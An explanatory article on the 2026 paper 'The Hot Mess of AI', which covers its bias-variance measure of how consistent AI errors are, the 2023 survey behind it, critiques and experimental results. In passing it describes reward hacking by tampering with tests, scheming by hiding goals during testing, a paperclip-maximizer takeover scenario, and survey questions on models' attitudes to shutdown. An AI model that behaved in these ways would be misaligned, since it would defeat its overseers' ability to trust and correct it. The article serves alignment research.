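# "The Hot Mess of AI": a 2026 study of whether AI errors are consistent or erratic

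## The question and its origin in a 2023 survey

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems go wrong and what kind of failure to expect from extremely capable ones. Such systems might consistently and skilfully pursue a goal nobody meant them to have, or they might act erratically, in ways that serve no goal. The study grew out of a March 2023 blog post by one of its authors, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence and by coherence.

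The standard example of the first kind of failure is the paperclip maximizer. In Sohl-Dickstein's version, the owner of a paperclip company tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI works out that the best plan involves overthrowing governments and paving the Earth with robotic factories. Each step of the plan serves the instruction. In a blog post accompanying their paper, Hägele and colleagues illustrate the second kind with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down even though nothing in the system was aiming for that.

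Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend. Developers can cause it through goal misspecification, training a model on an objective that differs from what they want. A related problem is reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training objective in an unintended way, such as by tampering with a program's tests instead of fixing the program. A wrong goal could also arise inside the model. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. A model would be scheming if it hid a goal of its own and behaved well during testing. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein counted erratic behaviour as a form of misalignment too, but the 2026 paper mostly uses the word for the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The main language models in the 2026 study are reasoning models, which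 are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

### The assumption of supercoherence

Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, starts with the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, which he divides into four steps. First, developers improve their models until they are as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, further improvement, by people or by the models themselves, produces superintelligent machines, which are far more intelligent than any human or human institution. Third, these machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. Fourth, if that goal differs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous, because taking control away from people would help a powerful enough agent achieve many different goals.

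Sohl-Dickstein argued that the third step contains an assumption its proponents rarely state. A machine that outthinks everyone poses this danger only if it also applies its intelligence to one well-defined goal for as long as it takes to seize power. He called this property supercoherence, which he defined as behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He treated intelligence and coherence as separate attributes, so a machine could have much of one and little of the other.

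He gave several reasons to doubt that they rise together. Humans, apparently the cleverest animals on the planet, change their goals and sabotage their own plans, and it is not obvious that clever people do so less than others. When language models do something unexpected, they are almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal. Their mistakes are poorly conceived and depend on small details of a prompt's wording or on the random numbers used to generate the answer. He also argued that pursuing only a single goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

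Sohl-Dickstein argued in a footnote that optimizing a model for a definite objective during training may not make it coherent. People mostly use a trained model in situations where the training objective no longer applies. For example, predicting the next word of a text is unlike almost everything that users want from a language model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, there is usually no fixed objective even during training, because the algorithms learn from out-of-date data and often train several interacting models at once.

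These doubts led him to a counter-hypothesis, the hot mess theory: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He did not think the doubts settled the matter. In much of the post, he complains that fears about AI rest on long verbal arguments that nobody can check, and he wanted to test one of their assumptions.

### The survey

Neither "intelligent" nor "coherent" has an agreed, measurable definition. The argument for catastrophe uses both words, so Sohl-Dickstein decided to measure what informed people meant by them. He recruited 14 acquaintances who all had a PhD or were working towards one, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists totalling 60 entities: one list each of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five participants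 then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the five had also compiled the list of organisms, so 14 people filled 15 roles. The 2026 paper gives the number of subjects as 15.

The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Their instructions were to judge its capability and ignore, as far as possible, how effectively it used its intelligence. The second group answered one question worded in three ways: how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", meaning one unchanging way of scoring outcomes, with the entity seeking the highest score; how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals; and to what degree the entity was not a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine learning models, the raters had to consider behaviour in use, not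 during training.

Sohl-Dickstein tried to keep opinions about AI risk out of the answers. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each one. Nobody rated both attributes, which kept raters from thinking about how the two were related.

He then averaged the ranks for each entity and plotted one attribute against the other. Among living creatures, the more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second. The same held among institutions and among machine learning models. But at the same estimated intelligence, machine learning models were judged far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether evolution explains the gap, since a species keeps an increase in intelligence only if it helps its members survive and reproduce.

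He put little weight on such comparisons, with good reason. At least one rater, lacking a better way to compare them, had placed every institution above every individual human in intelligence. A reader of the data noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, an early large language model, above an oak tree. The list of people ran only from about average intelligence upwards, because the participant who compiled it was uncomfortable naming anyone with a reputation for stupidity.

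The coherence rankings are the weakest part of the evidence. The intelligence raters largely agreed with one another, even about entities from different categories, but the coherence raters often ranked entities quite differently. The negative relation between intelligence and coherence was still larger than the standard errors of the averages, so it is unlikely to be just noise. But the coherence raters may still have been judging different properties, and Sohl-Dickstein himself suspected that they had read the question differently. He described the survey as a pilot experiment that collected the subjective judgements of a small, homogeneous group.

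### Caveats and objections

Sohl-Dickstein nonetheless concluded that if intelligence makes machines less coherent, people should worry less about an existential catastrophe from a machine with slightly wrong values, and expect harms closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. He added that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a supercoherent machine might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. One reader replied that a clever enough system could also pretend to be less coherent than it is.

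The post lists several ways its conclusion could mislead. The trend might reverse at some higher level of intelligence, if very intelligent agents examine their own behaviour and make it more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein thought people may already do something like this when they form organizations with a mission, and he proposed watching for the reversal in AI as a warning sign. The raters might also have mistaken plans they could not follow for a lack of plans. Perhaps crows are as coherent as sea anemones, and people understand less of what crows do.

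His most important caveat was that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold and the coherent fraction falls by half, the agent is five times as effective and presumably more dangerous. The survey could not show whether effective capability rises or falls, because the intelligence raters were told to disregard how well each entity used its abilities.

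The pseudonymous writer gwern developed this point further in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. The comment is a parody, with amoebas in the place of humans and humans in the place of superintelligent AI. Humans are much less coherent than amoebas, so by the logic of the post amoebas should have little to fear from them. But people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, mostly without noticing. The US Congress is a similar example. It ranked near the bottom for coherence in the survey, yet it still passes laws that bind and sometimes harm people.

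To infer safety from low coherence, gwern argued, one would have to assume that only something more coherent than an agent can harm it, which is false. It is more plausible that incoherence reduces the danger that comes with power. The net danger would then depend on how fast coherence falls compared with how fast power grows, and any realistic estimate of an agent's power may already account for its incoherence. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, still considered gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post. The comment does refute the inference from incoherence to safety, but it has less force against Sohl-Dickstein's other claim, about the form that failures will take, since a very powerful system could do enormous damage by accident.

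Other commenters disputed that the usual argument needs supercoherence. They said that an AI no more coherent than a human could take power if it were capable enough, and some were already planning for AI systems about as incoherent as people. One pointed out that developers do not select for intelligence alone, because a brilliant system that cannot stick to a task is of little use to customers. Training and the market therefore both favour intelligence combined with coherence, and one can restate the argument for catastrophe in terms of that combination.

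Other objections concerned the wording of the coherence question, which seems to favour simple things. A thermostat does very well on it, and Sohl-Dickstein placed one in the coherent but unintelligent corner of a diagram. Yet a thermostat only responds to a stimulus. It appears to pursue a steady temperature in an ordinary room, but it will not close an open window. Similarly, an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever when it is dry. The raters may therefore have ranked entities by how easily a simple description captures their behaviour, which would produce the negative relation with intelligence almost automatically. This seems a serious problem for comparing animals and plants, but a less obvious one for comparing companies with each other.

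For institutions, a commenter proposed a different explanation. The participant who listed them probably thought of notable ones, and an institution can become notable through either intelligence or coherence. Institutions with little of either would be left out. Among those listed, the less intelligent ones will then tend to be more coherent, even if the two traits are unrelated among institutions in general. Statisticians call this collider bias, and adding more raters would not remove it.

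### From rankings to repeated attempts

Sohl-Dickstein wrote that finding an objective measure of coherence, rather than relying on opinions, would be a major research contribution in itself. For machine learning models, he suggested measuring how stable their performance is under small changes to the task or to the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. He had already restated the hot mess theory in a footnote in statistical terms that suit this approach, as a claim about bias and variance. Bias is the part of a model's error that remains when its answers are averaged over many attempts at the same task, and variance is the part that comes from differences between the attempts. The hot mess theory predicts that variance will dominate, whereas in the usual story of a misaligned superintelligence, bias dominates because the machine reliably pursues some other goal.

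This version needs no raters, since a researcher can give a model the same task many times and compare the results. It is also a somewhat different claim, because the survey asked whether an entity's behaviour as a whole serves a single goal, while variance measures only how much the behaviour differs between attempts. The 2026 paper measures the share of a model's error that is due to variance.

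*The Hot Mess of AI* has five authors. Alexander Hägele, of the Swiss university EPFL, and Aryo Pradipta Gema, of the University of Edinburgh, worked on it in the summer of 2025 as members of the first Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Their co-authors were Henry Sleight of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein, both of Anthropic. They posted the first version on 30 January 2026 and a blog post about it in February. RobertM's critique appeared on 4 February. Replying below it, one author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and promised to revise the paper and the blog post. The revised paper, from April 2026, replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of its text. The abstract for ICLR 2026, the machine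 learning conference where the authors presented the work, also uses "error incoherence".

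## How the paper measures inconsistent error

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Each attempt produces a number f, the correct answer is y, and m is the average of all the attempts. The gap between one attempt and the correct answer then has two parts:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y). Over all the attempts, the last term averages to zero, because m − y is the same every time and the differences f − m cancel out around their own mean. What remains is

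average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)²

or error = bias² + variance.

Textbooks add a third term, irreducible noise, for randomness in the correct answers. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that every question has one correct answer and that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer will look biased.

Hägele and colleagues run one trained model repeatedly on the same task. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each successive piece of text at random from a probability distribution. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompts differ too. Each prompt contains a few example questions, and the researchers drew ten sets of examples and sampled three answers with each, which makes 30 attempts per question. In the textbook use of the decomposition, a statistician instead trains many models, on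 different samples of data or with different random seeds, and compares their predictions for the same input. High variance then means that what a model learns depends heavily on the data sample or random seed.

The paper's method suits a study of how a particular AI system will fail, but it changes the meaning of bias. If an accident of training leaves one model with a false belief that it repeats on every attempt, the paper counts the error as bias. The textbook method would count it as variance, because other training runs would not produce it.

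The result also depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. With a fixed prompt and a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost all its error is bias. For Qwen3, a family of openly available models, the authors used the recommended temperature of 0.6. They used a temperature of zero in an experiment with small models they had trained themselves, but there the variation comes from 4,096 different starting points.

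### Error-incoherence

To calculate error-incoherence, the variance share of error, for a set of questions, the authors add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

error-incoherence = sum of variances / sum of errors

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, while a value of 1 means that its average answer is exactly right and all the error comes from scatter around it. Hägele and colleagues explain in their blog post that they care more about what errors look like than how often they occur. A model can therefore make fewer errors than another and still have a higher error-incoherence.

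The coding experiment is the simplest example. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model edits a program, and unit tests (small automatic checks) determine whether the result works. Each test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. The researchers ran every model 30 times on each problem. The table applies their formula to two imaginary tests.

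| Test | Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 of 30 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| A and B, averaged | 30 of 60 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The variance is the same on both tests, but it makes up most of the error on test A and little of the error on test B. Its share of the combined error is 0.18, far below 0.5, the average of the two separate shares, because test B contributes nine times as much error as test A.

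For a single pass/fail test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error gives p, so the test's error-incoherence equals its pass rate. A model that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of 0. If the model improves until it passes nine times out of ten, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9, meaning it has become much more incoherent in the vocabulary of the paper's first version.

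Across many tests, the measure is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. The figure can therefore rise or fall as a model improves. If the model in the table learned to pass test A every time and did no better on test B, the combined figure would fall from 0.18 to 0.1, because the occasional failures on A would disappear and the mostly consistent failures on B would remain.

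Pass/fail scoring also treats all failures as the same. An agent that breaks the program in a different way on each of 30 runs, and fails the test every time, has an error-incoherence of 0 even though its behaviour is highly erratic. When a run exceeds 250 messages or one hour, "The Hot Mess of AI" treats the program as unchanged, so a model that always runs out of time appears to fail with perfect consistency.

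### The versions for multiple-choice questions

"The Hot Mess of AI" treats each attempt at a multiple-choice question as a list of probabilities, one for each option. If a model names only a letter, that option gets probability 1 and the others get 0. The main results for the commercial models come from a prompt that asks for a probability for every option, so that the answer can reflect uncertainty instead of a single guess.

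One way to measure the error is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest). The derivation above applies unchanged, with m as the ordinary average of the probabilities.

The main results use cross-entropy instead:

cross-entropy = −Σ y[c] log f[c]

Here c runs over the options, y[c] is the correct value and f[c] is the model's probability. Since y[c] is 0 for every wrong option, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. The paper's printed equation omits the minus sign, which would make the error negative. The average cross-entropy splits as follows:

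average cross-entropy = KL(y ‖ m) + average of KL(m ‖ f)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(y ‖ m) replaces bias², and the average of KL(m ‖ f) is the variance.

The split works only if m is a geometric mean. Computing m means averaging the logarithms of each option's probabilities over all attempts, exponentiating the averages, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If Z is their sum before rescaling, the variance is −log Z and the bias term is the average cross-entropy plus log Z, so the two add up to the error. Z equals 1 when all the attempts agree and shrinks as they diverge.

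For example, suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the right option a probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second. The geometric mean is 0.3 for each option, so Z is 0.6. With natural logarithms, the variance is 0.51 and the error is 1.20, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.42. The Brier version gives 0.39.

The two versions can differ much more when a model gives only a letter on each attempt. If an option gets zero probability on even one attempt, its geometric mean is zero, however confident the other attempts were, so the authors add a tiny amount (10⁻¹²) to every probability before rescaling. A model that picks one of four options at random then has a KL error-incoherence of about 0.93. Its Brier error-incoherence is only 0.5, because its average answer is also far from correct. Assigning 25% to every option on every attempt is equally uninformative,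 but gives an error-incoherence of 0 in both versions.

A value of the measure therefore means little by itself, and comparisons are informative only within one version of the measure and one answer format. But the authors ran their experiments with several versions and found similar trends.

"The Hot Mess of AI" also tries a version that counts each answer as right or wrong and uses the most common answer as the average. Bias is then 0 or 1, and variance is the share of attempts that differ from the most common answer. When the most common answer is wrong, a different answer can be right, so variance sometimes has to be subtracted from the error. The bias and variance terms for different questions then no longer add up to the total error, and the paper does not compute error-incoherence for this version.

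Some of the safety questions in "The Hot Mess of AI" are open-ended and have no correct answer. For these, the paper converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the 30 embeddings lie from their average. This gives a variance but no bias, so error-incoherence can't be calculated.

### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is almost 1. RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would differ between copies and change over time. He made an exception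 for models that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

His reply is reasonable about copies but weaker about time. The finding he cited, that error-incoherence rises with the length of an attempt, also comes from comparing separate attempts. A model could choose a goal at random at the start of each attempt and then pursue it competently. It would have high error-incoherence but also high within-run coherence, the degree to which the steps of one attempt serve a single goal. One commenter thought such a system would be unstable, since a model so weakly committed to its goal might well choose a different one the next day. That may be true, but the paper does not test it.

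RobertM also pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent, as does a rock. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives the rock an objective and a way to compare its results with that objective. Another commenter thought the objection unimportant because the paper is about highly capable systems. But the paper also looks for trends from weaker to stronger models. On a single pass/fail test, a model too weak ever to succeed has a measured inconsistency of 0, so any improvement must raise it.

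A more serious problem is that bias includes ignorance as well as unwanted goals. RobertM distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of propensity, meaning the model is not inclined to do what its developers want. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. The distinction still matters for interpreting the results, because a model that has learned a false fact about chemistry and a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer can have exactly the same bias.

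In its theoretical discussion, the paper divides bias into two parts: the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the one its developers intended. Ignorance and an unwanted goal that arose during training both belong to the first part, so this division does not separate them.

Imran, another LessWrong commenter, asked whether error-incoherence must rise with difficulty more or less by definition. Imran's reasoning was that models make more mistakes on complex tasks, with no reason to expect more coherent misalignment, so mistakes will account for a growing share of the error. This reasoning treats all mistakes as variance, but consistent mistakes count as bias. When a test becomes so hard that a model always fails it, error-incoherence on that test drops to 0. The paper's finding that error-incoherence rises on harder tasks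 is therefore an empirical result that could have come out the other way.

The measure also depends on the questions. A later LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that long chains of reasoning can plausibly justify more of a question's options than short ones can. Some of the variance would then come from the questions rather than the model. The number of tempting options can change the score considerably. Suppose a model picks the right answer 40% of the time on each of two four-option questions. On the first, all its wrong answers fall on the same option, which gives a Brier error-incoherence of 0.4. On the second, they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, which raises the figure to 0.6.

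Another commenter objected that variation is often deliberate. In many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, so a perfect player would look very incoherent. The commenter also wanted language models to vary their creative writing. The objection is weak for most of the paper's tasks, because the authors score results and not how the model reaches them. A model can write a different program on every run and have no error if every program passes the tests. The objection does apply to the open-ended safety questions, where any difference in meaning between answers adds to the variance. It would also apply to games, even if only wins and losses were scored, because the results of perfect play can vary by chance and the paper assumes no such noise.

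A later post on LessWrong accepted the measurements but argued that they combine three kinds of failure with different causes:

- The model takes in important information early on, but the information loses its influence over thousands of words of further work.
- The model never obtains the information, although one question or one use of a tool would have revealed the danger.
- The model considers everything relevant and still acts harmfully, because its values are wrong for that situation.

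The post predicted that fading information accounts for most of the measured incoherence, especially in long attempts. To test this, it proposed repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the model corrects itself, and giving the model an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that remained after both changes would suggest wrong values. The post reported no such experiment, so its prediction is a guess. The post is correct that variance shows only that attempts differ, not why. But a model may fail the same way on every attempt because it doesn't ask an obvious question or has the wrong values, and the paper would then count the failure as bias.

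### The word "incoherence"

RobertM complained that the paper and the publicity around it switched between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". A commenter on the critique compared this to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, in which AI researchers name a new technical quantity after a familiar human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait. The commenter argued that to justify the name, researchers would have to show that the quantity and the trait are alike in all important respects.

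One of the authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. In the same reply, the author listed two other meanings of coherence that matter for alignment but that the paper does not address: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are strongly correlated. The second is close to within-run coherence.

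The name they adopted, "error-incoherence", at least limits the claim to errors. Sohl-Dickstein said the updated blog post makes explicit throughout that the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. This share is separate from how total error changes as models become more capable, and from how consistent a model's successful attempts are.

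## What the experiments on language models found

### Models and tests

Hägele and colleagues ran four kinds of test on three commercial reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and on Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models were recent at the time of the experiments, in the summer of 2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them.

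| Test | What it covers | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with several options, which are hard to answer by searching the web | 30 per question (10 prompts, 3 answers each) |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, 100 from each of 57 subjects | 30 per question (10 prompts, 3 answers each) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems in real software that an agent has to fix | 30 per problem |
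| Model-Written Evaluations | Questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being shut down or having its goals changed | 30 per question |

The authors used only the human-written part of the last collection, despite its name. They asked the safety questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, but could measure only variance for the open-ended form.

Thirty attempts per question give a stable average for bias and variance over many questions, but not necessarily stable values for each question. The authors checked this by collecting 100 answers from o3-mini to each GPQA question and recalculating both from smaller samples.

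### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. For the coding problems, they used the number of actions the agent took instead of reasoning length. Groups with longer reasoning or more actions had higher error-incoherence. On GPQA, both bias and variance increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster.

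The relation was stronger in some models than in others. On the coding problems, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

The multiple-choice safety questions gave noisier results. The authors left out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so their graphs make these results look more uniform than they were. They plotted all the open-ended sets, and in nearly all of them the answers varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. As an example, they show a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switches between two options on almost every attempt. They chose it because its variance was among the highest in the data.

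Sohl-Dickstein called the relation between length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". Even RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, thought the paper could have honestly reported this result, and the dispute is about what explains it.

One explanation is difficulty. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found a similar link on four other benchmarks, where the median wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much text as the median right one. However, GPQA's difficulty ratings hardly predict how long models reason. Different models tend to reason for longest about the same questions, so length seems to reflect what is hard for models rather than what people consider hard.

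Imran objects that harder tasks trivially bring more inconsistent mistakes. That fits this explanation, although consistent failures would lower the measured inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues accept that the result may be unsurprising, but they point out that the commercial models could express doubt as probabilities instead of guessing. On the hard questions, even these probabilities changed from one attempt to the next.

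### Comparing attempts at the same question

To separate length from difficulty, the authors split each question's attempts at the median length, so both halves covered the same questions. Average accuracy on GPQA was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. Splitting the coding runs at the median number of actions gave the same result.

Errors can become less consistent without becoming more frequent. Suppose a model takes a two-question test. In its short attempts it always gets the first right and the second wrong, and in its long attempts it gets each right half the time. Accuracy is 50% either way, but with pass/fail scoring, error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

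This could happen even if greater length does not cause inconsistency. A model may have a usual answer to a question, right or wrong, that it reaches quickly on most attempts. On some attempts, the random choices in its text may bring up a difficulty, so it writes more and sometimes settles on a different answer. The shorter half of the attempts would then contain mostly usual answers, and the longer half would contain most of the exceptions.

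The short LessWrong critique makes a related argument. The critic accepted the correlation and agreed that the two halves needed similar accuracy, since otherwise the shorter half might contain more of the right answers. But the critic argued that if longer reasoning can justify more of the options, the same data would appear whatever the models were like, so the experiment could not support a conclusion about them. The critic is right that the split does not identify a cause. But a question with several plausible answers produces inconsistency only in a model that cannot tell which is right, so this explanation still depends on the models. It also fits the coding problems less well, because they have no list of options.

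The finding that shorter and longer attempts are similarly accurate may not hold in general. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, also split the attempts at each question by length, and found that the shorter half was more accurate at every level of difficulty. Longer attempts would naturally be less accurate if models write more when an attempt is going badly, but lower accuracy would not by itself make errors less consistent.

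### Making models reason for longer

Changing the length of a model's reasoning tests more directly whether length causes inconsistency. The authors varied the reasoning budgets of the three commercial models, from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper describes budget settings only for the commercial models, so the evidence for this reduction appears to come from o3-mini and o4-mini.

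Larger reasoning budgets reduced error-incoherence, but they should have increased it if length alone made errors inconsistent. The reduction was much smaller than the gap between short and long attempts, however. The companies have not published how their budget settings work, and a larger budget may change how a model reasons as well as how much.

The authors suspect that it gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes. They looked for evidence by measuring how often the word "Wait", a possible sign of self-correction, appeared in Qwen3's reasoning relative to the length of the text. On GPQA, the word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were less consistent when the word was more frequent, the opposite of what successful correction would produce.

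In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) intervened more forcefully by prompting medium-sized models to keep thinking after they would normally have stopped. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the answers became more varied. This is evidence that extra reasoning can cause inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues object that prompting a model to continue may not resemble what happens when a model reasons for longer on its own.

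Turning reasoning on at all seems to have the opposite effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. With reasoning on, wrong answers agreed more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), though several of the individual differences could be due to chance. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, agreement rose from 61% to 74%.

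Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and in all nine the wrong answers still agreed more often when the models reasoned. This is evidence against the idea that more reasoning always makes errors less consistent. It does not contradict the median split, because it concerns only agreement among wrong answers, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong ones. The large difference between short and long attempts at the same question probably reflects the model's uncertainty more than the length itself.

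The evidence that length contributes to the problem is better for agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks by models from 11 families. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools in a similar way, and the study found that random variation leads agents away from that pattern. The drift builds up over a run rather than coming from a single early mistake, so it can do more damage in a longer run. This conclusion assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to anything else that affects success. On tasks that agents always failed, they consistently took a wrong path, which the study attributes to a lack of capability.

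### Ensembling

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent by cancelling out some of the variation. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of E answers. They compared ten groups that shared no answers, so each group could contain at most 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, and bias stayed the same.

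Any average of independent attempts behaves like this, so the result was predictable from the definitions. If a single attempt has variance V and squared bias B², then

error-incoherence of the ensemble = (V/E) / (B² + V/E) = V / (E·B² + V)

A model whose error is half bias and half variance has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Averaging its outputs in groups of 32 lowers this to 1/33, or about 0.03, but averaging doesn't reduce bias, so half of the original error remains.

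In practice, much of the error can remain. In Althoubi's tests on a set of mathematics problems, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer removed about a quarter of the errors, for both reasoning and other models. The method also suits questions better than actions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually cannot go back and try again.

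### The effect of model size

Replying to Imran, a commenter agreed that the relation with difficulty was not very surprising, but thought it might be surprising if the share of variance also grew as models became more intelligent. The authors tested this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, treating the groups with the longest reasoning as the hardest, and compared model sizes within each group.

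Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones. If bias² is proportional to N⁻ᵃ and variance to N⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, then

variance / bias² is proportional to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ

The variance share therefore grows with model size when a is greater than b, even though both kinds of error are shrinking. In the hardest group of questions, a was slightly greater, so the remaining errors became less consistent as models got larger. On easy questions, they became more consistent. The authors call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and in one place say that error-incoherence there "remains constant or increases".

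They found a similar pattern for Qwen3 on GPQA. They then tested two families that are not reasoning models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, by prompting them to reason step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with model size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Across both benchmarks, reasoning length predicted Qwen3's error-incoherence much better than model size did.

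The authors grouped questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, which may exaggerate the pattern because long reasoning goes with inconsistency. The hardest group will tend to contain questions on which that model is inconsistent, and the easiest group questions on which it is consistent. Smaller models reason at length about many of the same questions, but not all of them, so the largest model could look less consistent than they do on hard questions and more consistent on easy ones partly because of the selection. Grouping by the reasoning length of an unrelated model would reduce this problem.

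### The dispute over how the authors reported it

According to the paper's abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment, but larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this selective emphasis, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. On one benchmark, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

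RobertM originally made a stronger claim, that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. A commenter objected that the commercial models show no clear order, since Sonnet 4 is more consistent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. RobertM agreed that the original wording was sloppy and changed it.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He pointed to the paper's summary figure, where two of three panels show a clear positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two panels show the 2023 opinion survey and the toy optimizer, an experiment with very small models trained on one artificial task. The third panel, the only one with measurements of ordinary language models, shows mixed results, so the figure does not answer RobertM's criticism.

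Hägele and colleagues are more careful in the revised blog post than in the abstract. They describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and conclude that scaling alone will not eliminate incoherent errors. The evidence supports this description better than it supports the phrase in the abstract.

### Later measurements

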